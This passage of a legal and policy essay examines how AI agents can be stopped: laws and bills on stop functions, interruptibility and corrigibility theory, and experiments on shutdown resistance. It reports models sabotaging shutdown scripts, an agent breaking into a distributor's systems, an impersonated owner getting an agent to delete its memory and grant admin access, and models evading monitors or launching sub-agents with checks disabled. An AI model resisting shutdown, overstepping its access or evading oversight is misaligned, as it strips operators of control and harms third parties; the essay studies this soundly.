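Perez asks four questions about every such rule: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. A case in the United States shows why he separates them. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By 1 July, it had trained a filter against the bypass and restored access.

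Anthropic could cut off access, but only bluntly. The department relied on export controls because no American law gave it the power to stop AI models. Anthropic thought the bypass was too narrow to justify a halt, and the two sides disagreed about whose judgement of the models' safety should prevail. A reliable off switch would not have settled any of these disputes.

The table applies the four questions to the laws and bills described above.

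| Law or bill | What people must be able to stop | Who may stop it or order a stop | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The deployer and its overseers; the provider; authorities only through market rules | Reason to consider that there is a risk | Mainly the provider's and deployer's |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and derivatives the developer controls | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer's |
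| H.R. 9917 (pending) | Output, access, particular uses or the whole system | The company; the Secretary of Homeland Security | For an order, a covered incident that has occurred | The company's and the Secretary's |
| Korea's informatization act | Nothing binding; the minister may recommend a shutdown function | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The agency's |
| Vietnam's AI law | An AI system | Developers and providers; state agencies | A serious incident | The company's and the agency's |

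The last column leaves out outsiders. In the purchasing example, the distributor whose system was under attack might have been the first to notice. Under the AI Act, it could complain to the authority about a high-risk system, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The Emirati civil code goes further and allows a person threatened by a dangerous thing to demand that its guardian act.

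### Does a mandatory button change anything?

A sceptic would say requiring a stop function changes very little. If the law had forced Firm B to install a stop and nothing more, Firm B would have been in the same position as Firm A, and the stranger would still have lost $50,000.

Perez describes a death that supports the sceptic. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, people passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later. Anybody was allowed to press the button, but none of the passengers had the job of doing so.

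The argument for requiring a stop function is that it takes away a firm's choice to remain unable to stop its agent. Giving someone authority to stop an agent doesn't help if they have no technical means to do it, and Perez's small sample of incidents with autonomous systems suggests that the technical means are usually what is missing. A supporter of H.R. 9917 quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu similarly argues that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut their systems down. Another supporter expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers from those that cannot. If that always happened, Firm B would have bought a stop function without a law requiring it.

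A duty to have a stop function would also change the lawsuit. Not having one would itself be a breach, so Firm B could no longer treat its absence as just one of the circumstances that night. If Firm B had installed one, a court could ask why nobody used it. The stranger might still lose on causation, but Firm B would no longer be better off without a stop function.

The sceptic's objection is weaker against the AI Act than against the American bills. The Act requires a deployer to choose people with the authority to intervene, and to suspend the system when the deployer has reason to think it poses a risk. H.R. 9917 authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an order only after an incident. It does not specify who inside the company must act before then, or how quickly.

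Both approaches are weakest on speed. OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to check whether an alert about one of its agents is genuine, according to Goryachev's *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026). An agent can cancel a reservation in seconds. Goryachev proposes that companies measure the time from an alert to a stopped agent in a real test. A legislature could make that test part of the duty and set a time limit based on how fast the agent can do damage. If a firm's agent can lose a stranger $50,000 in a second but takes half an hour to stop, the firm may well comply with a law that requires a stop button, but it would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

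## Interruptible agents in theory: why an agent may accept or resist being stopped

A law can make Firm B install a stop button, but how well the button works also depends on the agent. Unlike an escalator, which does nothing to keep people away from its button, an AI agent chooses how to reach its goal, and some ways of reaching it involve avoiding the stop, disabling it or finishing before anyone can use it. For about a decade, computer scientists and philosophers have studied mathematically which kinds of agent would do this. Their models are much simpler than a commercial agent, but they help to separate the operator's contribution to a working stop from the provider's.

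### What a learning agent learns from interruptions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that learns this way. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

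The robot learned to avoid being shut down, although nobody programmed it to, because it learned from interruptions as it would from a slippery floor. If it had been able to disable the button, it might have learned to do that too.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not permanently distort what it learns. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with another one, such as "stop moving". As the agent keeps learning, its own policy must converge to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

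The proof requires the agent to ignore the button sometimes, with a probability that falls towards zero, because the agent must explore to learn and constant interruptions could prevent that. Under one schedule that works, an agent that has been in a situation n times ignores a press there with probability 1/√n, which is 10% after a hundred visits and 1% after ten thousand. Designers can choose lower rates, but not zero. A firm would struggle to defend a stop button that fails one time in ten, so this kind of learning should take place in a simulator.

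Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest value of Q(s′, a′) for any possible next action a′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action a′ that the agent actually takes

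Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose someone shuts the robot down just after it goes outside. Q-learning still bases the value of being outside on the best action available there, which is carrying a box. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, shutting down, and so lowers its estimate of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring every option, and that Sarsa is not. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, the modified version updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it.

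Two agents with the same task and the same stop button could therefore react differently to a year of interruptions if their learning rules differ, and the operator probably wouldn't know which rule the provider had used. If an agent keeps learning after delivery, the operator's use of the button could teach it to avoid being stopped.

These results do not carry over directly to language models. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it is easy to make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of working from a table of values, and they include most of the reinforcement learning that companies apply to language models.

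Safe interruptibility also does not ensure that an agent stops in a safe state, because an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every day, which should put its work in order beforehand. They say this may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

An agent may also have a positive reason to let someone stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

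Suppose Firm A's agent is considering a large order. It believes the order has a 70% chance of gaining the firm $10,000 and a 30% chance of losing it $20,000. A manager can tell which would happen.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a manager who never makes a mistake is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the manager lets a good order through and stops a bad one.

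The agent does best by deferring, even though it expects the order to be profitable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never gains by bypassing them. If the robot also thinks its action could turn out good or bad, it does strictly better by deferring.

Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the order is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e. This is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the agent would still defer to a manager who was only slightly better than a coin toss.

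A more confident agent tolerates fewer mistakes from its manager. If it is 95% sure that the order is worth 10, acting at once is worth 8.5 on average, and it defers only to a manager who errs less than about 10% of the time. If it is certain, it bypasses any manager who might ever stop a good order. That could be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to let the child switch the car off.

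They also derive a formula for when the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is σ² × R − |μ| × C, where C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess and R measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. If the person presses the button at random, R is zero and the robot gains nothing by consulting them.

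A poor supervisor therefore makes an agent of this kind less safe, both by missing some of the harm and by giving the agent less reason to ask. An operator that leaves oversight to an exhausted or untrained employee weakens its own ability to stop the agent. Slow answers have the same effect. If nobody replies until morning and the component sells out overnight, the agent may gain nothing by waiting. In the Singapore working group's example, Alice's assistant went ahead with its hack for much the same reason.

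A provider could make the agent less confident, but an agent with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also covers only a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

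The way a provider collects training data could also make supervisors look less reliable than they are. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people cannot always compare two answers, for example when one is kinder and the other more accurate. If they have to choose anyway, they may choose differently the next time. The agent sees this inconsistency as error, and deferring is then never the best choice for an agent that has no doubt about what people want. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they cannot compare the two.

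### Corrigibility and why a simple reward does not produce it

The off-switch game makes an agent's deference depend on its opinion of the person at the switch. Most operators would prefer an agent that stops whatever it thinks of them. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described what such an agent would be like and called it corrigible. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their four conditions. A corrigible agent:

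- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

An agent that merely obeys does not meet all of these requirements. It might shut down whenever someone presses the button but fail to mention that the button has come loose. It might also have passed part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent, that keeps working after the first one stops. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) accounts for sub-agents by separating the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any sub-agents have shut down too.

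The obvious way to build a corrigible agent is to reward it for stopping. A utility function gives each outcome a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score. Suppose completing a purchase scores 10. There are three ways to score being stopped, and each causes trouble:

- If it scores 0, the agent gains by preventing the stop. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's much-quoted version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".
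- If it scores 15, the agent gains by getting itself stopped, perhaps by frightening the night manager.
- If it scores exactly 10, the agent has no reason to interfere with the button in either direction, but also no reason to spend a cent on repairing it.

Soares and colleagues studied ways of adjusting a utility function like this. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

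The philosopher Thorstad thinks the coffee argument proves less than people suppose. An agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying switched on may help it get the coffee but conflict with that goal. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks resistance is inevitable. But someone, usually the provider, has to give the agent the second goal and enough reason to follow it.

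Researchers sometimes mean different things by an agent that accepts shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting if it eventually shuts down, even after resisting for a while, and acknowledges that other definitions are stricter. A purchasing agent can cause harm in seconds, so a provider's claim that its model "does not resist shutdown" would mean little without a time limit.

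### Thornley's theorems and the proposal of incomplete preferences

The three scores above illustrate a more general difficulty. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest these properties are hard to combine.

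According to the first theorem, an agent will try to keep people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to get the button pressed. The second theorem implies that an agent able to distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

The third is about patience, meaning how much an agent cares about later rewards. Thornley shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. Suppose an agent gains 1 for every day it runs. If each day counts for half as much as the day before, staying on is worth 2. If each day counts for 99% as much, staying on is worth 100, and the agent will give up far more to avoid being stopped. A firm that wants an agent to manage its supplies over several months needs one with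 both patience and good discrimination.

The first theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences and plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering itself, only about its consequences.

Thorstad disputes this last assumption with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent's preferences might likewise depend on whether someone has asked it to stop. A request is also evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise ignore urgent requests, and that nobody has shown it would.

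Thorstad examines the claim that agents would resist a stop even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He replies that his dog does not always do what he wants, but it will not eat him. That is a fair answer to the claim, but it is less reassuring in a case about civil liability, because an agent could care enough about people never to endanger humanity and still ignore a stop for the minute it needed to secure a scarce component.

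It is also uncertain what an agent will do in situations its training did not cover. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 that an agent is likely to resist shutdown in some of these situations if every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. Thorstad rejects that assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. Providers could reduce the uncertainty by including many shutdown requests in training.

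Thornley's own remedy drops the requirement that an agent be able to rank any two outcomes. A person choosing between careers in music and law may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if one of them paid an extra $100 a year. If she were exactly indifferent between the two, the extra money would decide her choice. Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete.

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers good work to bad work, whether it runs until noon or until five. But it has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at five, even if it would achieve more by five. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay a stop.

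Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 using small computer games. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded them for choosing short and long games equally often, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices a lot. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 99. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 99. Thornley's kind of agent chooses each half the time and averages 50. It still gets the highest possible score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. They acknowledge that this measure differs from what people normally mean by useful.

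An agent with no preference about when it stops may still use the button. In the game, the ideal agent extends its own run half the time. If a purchasing agent could tamper with a stop without losing anything, this design would give it no reason not to, so the operator would still have to make tampering difficult.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues keep the idea of rewarding obedience but change how the reward works. Suppose obeying a stop is worth 100 to Firm A's agent and each completed order is worth 10. The agent obeys if it would otherwise complete five more orders, but not if it would complete eleven. A larger bonus only raises the number of orders needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus doesn't help either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

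One proposed solution is for the agent to compare options in two stages, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letters only if the first letters are the same. The agent first checks which options comply with the person's command about stopping. It considers the value of the work only to choose between options that do equally well on that check, so the work can never be valuable enough to justify ignoring a command to stop.

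Whether an action counts as complying depends on what the person has said. If the training data do not record whether someone had asked the agent to stop, the agent learns whichever behaviour people preferred more often. That would probably be carrying on, since people usually want an agent to continue. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the priority of complying into the agent and letting it learn only the value of different kinds of work.

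Absolute rules are often impractical. Every car journey carries a small risk of killing someone, so an agent that gave absolute priority to not killing people might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues think a stop command is easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear. But something must take over after the agent stops, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

Their solution has a similar problem when it is uncertain whether a stop will work. An agent that put obedience above everything else would give up any amount of work for a slightly better chance of receiving the next stop command, so it might spend all day testing its own stop button. Absolute obedience also makes it more important to check who is giving the command, as Perez's case of the copied display name shows.

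Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement the two stages to future research. Their model also leaves out time, so it does not rule out an agent that acts early to influence whether anyone can press the button later.

### An agent whose main goal is to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent would do useful work as its second choice, while it could not switch itself off.

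The design uses two sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a program can reach. One sits inside the other, with an off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers would also let the agent escape from it. For example, if they are worried about the agent gaining unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it.

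In the purchasing case, the worrying ability was breaking into other companies' computers. The provider could have protected the off switch with security slightly easier to break than the distributor's. If the design had worked, the agent would have shut itself down before it touched the reservation. Firm A would have been short of a component, but the stranger would have kept its $50,000.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

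- For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Perez observes that no engineer can supply the last of these. Perez and Conitzer both worry that a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. What the company did after such a shutdown could be useful evidence for a court. A provider would look careful if it investigated, but if it merely made the switch harder to reach, it would have ignored a warning from its own product.

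Conitzer also doubts the third assumption. A language model trained to finish every task might put off the shutdown until it had completed its secondary work. A simple version using one of today's models might instead spend all its time looking for the switch. A firm could also depend on an agent for years and then lose it when it finally found a way to shut itself down.

### What a court could infer

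Suppose Firm A's night manager had pressed stop in time, but the agent had already moved its task to another account because it had learned in training that frozen accounts lead to lost orders. Firm A had a stop and someone entitled to use it, but it could not have interrupted the agent. The cause was the provider's training, which Firm A could neither see nor change. Under the interruption test, Firm A would not be responsible, and neither would the provider if it had no stop of its own, even though the provider had created the problem.

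A court should therefore hesitate to assume that the ability to interrupt an agent depends only on the operator. The provider chooses how the agent learns, how confident it is, and how much weight it gives to a request to stop, while the operator chooses the supervisor, how quickly that person must respond, and which accounts the agent can access. The operator would have a good argument for recovering some or all of the damages from the provider if the stop failed because of the provider's choices, but a much weaker one if it failed because the only supervisor was asleep.

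None of these results guarantees that an agent built on a current language model will accept being stopped. The proofs concern agents that follow a known learning rule or have clearly defined preferences. A language model's behaviour comes from several stages of training and from everything in its instructions. As Conitzer notes, giving it a goal in a prompt does not mean that it will simply pursue that goal. Experiments can measure how often particular models resist, but a low rate in a test is a weaker assurance than a proof.

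This could help either side in a lawsuit against the provider. In many American states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A stranger who argued that the provider should have supplied a perfectly corrigible model would probably fail, since nobody knows how to build one. It would be easier to argue that the provider should have trained the model on stop requests, warned its customers that the model might not comply, or supplied a stop that worked whether or not the model complied.

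Perez draws a similar conclusion for lawmakers. If engineers cannot build a reliable stop into the agent, lawmakers cannot create one by requiring it, but they can require controls that the agent cannot change or get around. Firm A's stop could have been such a control, since it did not act through the model. It would have failed only if the agent had another account or another copy of the program. An operator can test for this by pressing stop during a realistic task and checking whether anything keeps running.

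## Experiments on whether AI models accept shutdown

Since 2025, several research groups have told language models in the middle of a task that a shutdown was coming, and recorded how they responded. Some models stopped, some carried on working, and some disabled the mechanism meant to stop them. If Firm A's night manager had asked the agent to stop and it had carried on, the firm might cite these results to argue that it never really controlled the agent. The results support that argument only to the extent that the method of stopping the model in the experiment resembles the one the firm had.

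### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems, but the shutdown program was on the same computer, where the model could tamper with it.

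According to Perez, the researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, though rates varied widely. In Palisade's first results, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the mechanism, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

Explicitly instructing models to allow the shutdown reduced their interference but did not end it. Some resistance remained after Palisade clarified the wording and tried placing the instruction in either the user's message or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it. Operators usually write the system prompt, so they should not assume that an instruction there ensures they can shut the model down.

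### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions?

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because of conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive. The models had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which instruction mattered more. The team rebuilt the experiment and ran each of the main versions 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

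| Version of the experiment | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

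The 7% figure makes the model look worse than it was because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the two clarified versions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Gemini never resisted shutdown when it learned that another model would replace it, or when the shutdown came after its work was done. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted at least sometimes in these cases. The revised title of the Palisade paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also emphasizes unfinished work.

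These results do not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown might be a trick or part of the puzzle, and a model's reaction to a threat it treats as fake is poor evidence of how it would react to a real one. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In the DeepMind team's version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own.

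Critics add that the distinction may not matter much, because Russell's coffee argument applies even to a model that pursues only its current task, and that an instruction that works in one situation may not work in the next. Others reply that if a clear statement of priorities works, operators can include one in every task.

The stranger who lost $50,000 has no reason to care who is right, but a court dividing the loss between operator and provider might. Suppose the provider's manual recommended a sentence giving priority to stop requests, and that sentence would have made Firm A's agent stop. An operator that left it out would look careless. If the operator included the sentence and the agent carried on anyway, the provider's training would be the more likely cause.

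### How common is resistance in ordinary work?

Palisade designed its test to create a conflict, so the results are weak evidence of how often one arises at work. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed 21 agents in more realistic situations with no malicious instructions. In one, doctors at an overcrowded hospital are waiting for an agent to summarise patient records, which it could do faster by sending the records to an outside service. Each situation offered at least one safe way to proceed.

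The agents took a harmful action in 15.8% of cases when threatened with shutdown or restriction, compared with 26.0% when tempted by a shortcut and 20.9% across all situations. The 15.8% counts harmful acts such as deceiving people or leaking data, so it does not measure how often agents refuse an order to stop. Still, it suggests that resistance to shutdown is not the most common way for an agent to go wrong. The purchasing agent's break-in was a shortcut, and Firm A would have needed to stop the agent for that reason whether or not it accepted being stopped.

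Chen and colleagues also tried a general instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour. Across 400 situations, it reduced harmful actions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 20% to 17%. It prevented them in about 8% of the situations but introduced new ones in another 5%. A general instruction therefore seems much less effective than a specific rule about which instruction comes first.

### Results from 2026

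In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They took 150 recordings of programming work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted six kinds of request to stop at each point, and recorded each model's next move, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two thirds of the recordings came from the standard benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the rest came from real developers' sessions.

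The models could use a separate program to check whether a request to stop came from the operator. With this check available, they failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the worst result, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. In the developers' sessions, it failed to stop in 18.2% of tests when the request was to stop now, with no reason given.

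The reasons models give for not stopping mostly concern the task or the authority of the person asking. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the responses that failed to stop described the request as suspicious, and 22.0% put the task first. One model, Kimi K3, received a shutdown request about a nearly exhausted budget and hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out. In another test, it confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed stopping because it had not submitted its finished work. A purchasing agent one step away from placing an order might do the same, and that last step may be the one that harms somebody. These explanations fit the DeepMind team's interpretation, but a model's stated reason does not prove what caused its behaviour.

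Low rates of resistance in these tests don't rule out some risks. Biyani and colleagues measured responses to shutdown requests that had already arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would have scored perfectly. They also tested only software work. A model may behave differently when the shutdown concerns another model. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper in which all seven models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. A firm that relies on one agent to stop another should test that arrangement separately.

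### The impostor and the case for authentication

An agent can also stop for the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of the stranger who used an owner's name. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, took instructions from its owner, Chris. A researcher changed his display name to "Chris" and wrote to Ash in the channel they had already been using. Ash refused his requests because his account's permanent Discord ID had not changed.

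The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted him as the owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave him administrative access. The case summary also lists a system shutdown among the requests Ash carried out, but the published screenshot shows Ash only starting to prepare one.

Storing Chris's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would have helped on Discord but not necessarily elsewhere. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it cannot reliably distinguish its owner's order from a similar-looking sentence in an email or spreadsheet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily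 than the company's Opus 5. The problem has therefore not disappeared in newer models.

A digital signature is a better check of who sent a stop request than a name. The operator uses a secret key to attach a code to each request, and a separate program uses a matching public key to confirm that the code is genuine. A stranger who copies the operator's name still cannot produce the code. The request should also include the time it was sent and the task it concerns; otherwise, somebody could resend an old one.

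Biyani and colleagues repeated part of their experiment without such a check, using plain, unsigned requests. In a further test, they hid 32 fake stop requests for each model in files and query results that the models read during their work. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped by a fake request, no signature check |
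|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that were hardest to fool also tended to ignore genuine requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for its operator but also for most of the fake requests, while Qwen ignored every fake request and nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek did fairly well with both kinds of request. With the check, six of the seven models obeyed genuine requests more often. The signature may not fully explain this improvement, because the instructions that came with it also listed stopping as one of the permitted replies, which could have removed some doubt about whether stopping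 was allowed.

A signature on a stop request cannot ensure that the model stops. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures to stop came after the program had confirmed the request was genuine.

### Who "could" stop an agent that obeys strangers?

Suppose Firm A's agent would stop for anybody who emailed it under the purchasing manager's name. The distributor or any of the firm's competitors could then have stopped the break-in by impersonating the manager. Read literally, the interruption test would make all of them responsible for the stranger's loss. The requirement that a person be entitled to stop the agent excludes them from responsibility, but a court would still have to work out from contracts and job descriptions who was entitled.

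Authentication makes this easier to prove, because only people with a key can give a valid order and the system can record which key they used. But the firm decides who gets a key. If it gave the only one to a junior buyer who worked days, the buyer would be responsible under the test during the day and nobody would be at night, because of the firm's own choice. Holding a key is therefore better evidence of who was supposed to act than of who should pay.

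Strict authentication can also lock out people with good reason to stop the agent. A manager who has lost her key would be rejected like an impostor, and the distributor, who may notice the attack first, has no key. One solution is to require less proof of identity for a pause than for anything permanent. Firm A could let any employee suspend purchasing for ten minutes, but require a signature to delete files, restart the agent or change who is in charge. Ash's impostor would then have interrupted the agent instead of taking it over. Unless human dispatchers could take over at once, an ambulance service would need a stricter rule even for a pause, because a false stop could delay help.

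An operator that accepts stop requests from anybody may also be liable for the harm a false request causes. The impostor would be the obvious defendant, but after the publication of *Agents of Chaos*, an operator would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone changing a display name to impersonate another person.

### Asking the model to stop and cutting its access

Firm A's manager could send the agent a message asking it to stop, which works only if the model complies. The manager could also revoke the agent's passwords, end its program or cut its network connection, none of which needs the model's cooperation.

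The external measure has to match the harm. Revoking Firm A's passwords might not have stopped the purchasing agent, because it had broken into the distributor's system and was using access that Firm A had never given it. The manager would have had to end the program or disconnect it as well. Some services keep accepting a login for a while after an operator revokes the password, so the operator needs to know how long each revocation takes to work.

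Palisade left the shutdown mechanism where the model could change it, and Biyani's group sent the model a request, so neither tested a stop that works without the model's cooperation. The 97% and 47.5% figures show that an operator should not rely on that cooperation, but they do not show that an operator who controls the agent's accounts and servers cannot stop it. Anthropic did not need the models to agree when it withdrew two of them from all users in June 2026.

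If the agent ignores the manager's message, that alone does not show that Firm A was unable to interrupt it. The firm should also have to explain which external controls it had, when somebody used them, and why they failed. If it had none, its position is close to Firm B's. The answer may be different for an individual employee. A buyer who had only a chat window and typed "stop" as soon as the agent went wrong did everything she could, even though her employer could have done more. The agent's refusal may also explain a delay, since a manager who reasonably tried a message first would have lost time before cutting the agent off.

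An external control must be one the agent cannot bypass or disable. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching sub-agents with those checks disabled. The model apparently did this to complete the user's task. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but a firm that runs thousands of agents could still encounter one.

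Somebody also has to notice that the agent needs stopping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that alerts people who can halt the model's work. They can do so whether or not the model accepts it, but they need the alert first. OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. An operator whose monitor missed the problem would be in the same position as a German supervisor whose car sends no signal.

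A model's cooperation does not prove that the operator was in control. Biyani and colleagues note that a reply agreeing to terminate does not establish that the process has stopped for good. Ash, an agent studied by Shapira and colleagues, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered the next person who wrote to it because it had no function for ignoring messages or halting itself. Other agents in the study turned brief requests into background programs with no end point, which could keep running after the conversation ended. If a firm claims that it stopped its agent at 2 a.m., a court should therefore check the server and account records rather than rely on the agent's last message.

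## A long task with no time to intervene: the PocketOS database deletion

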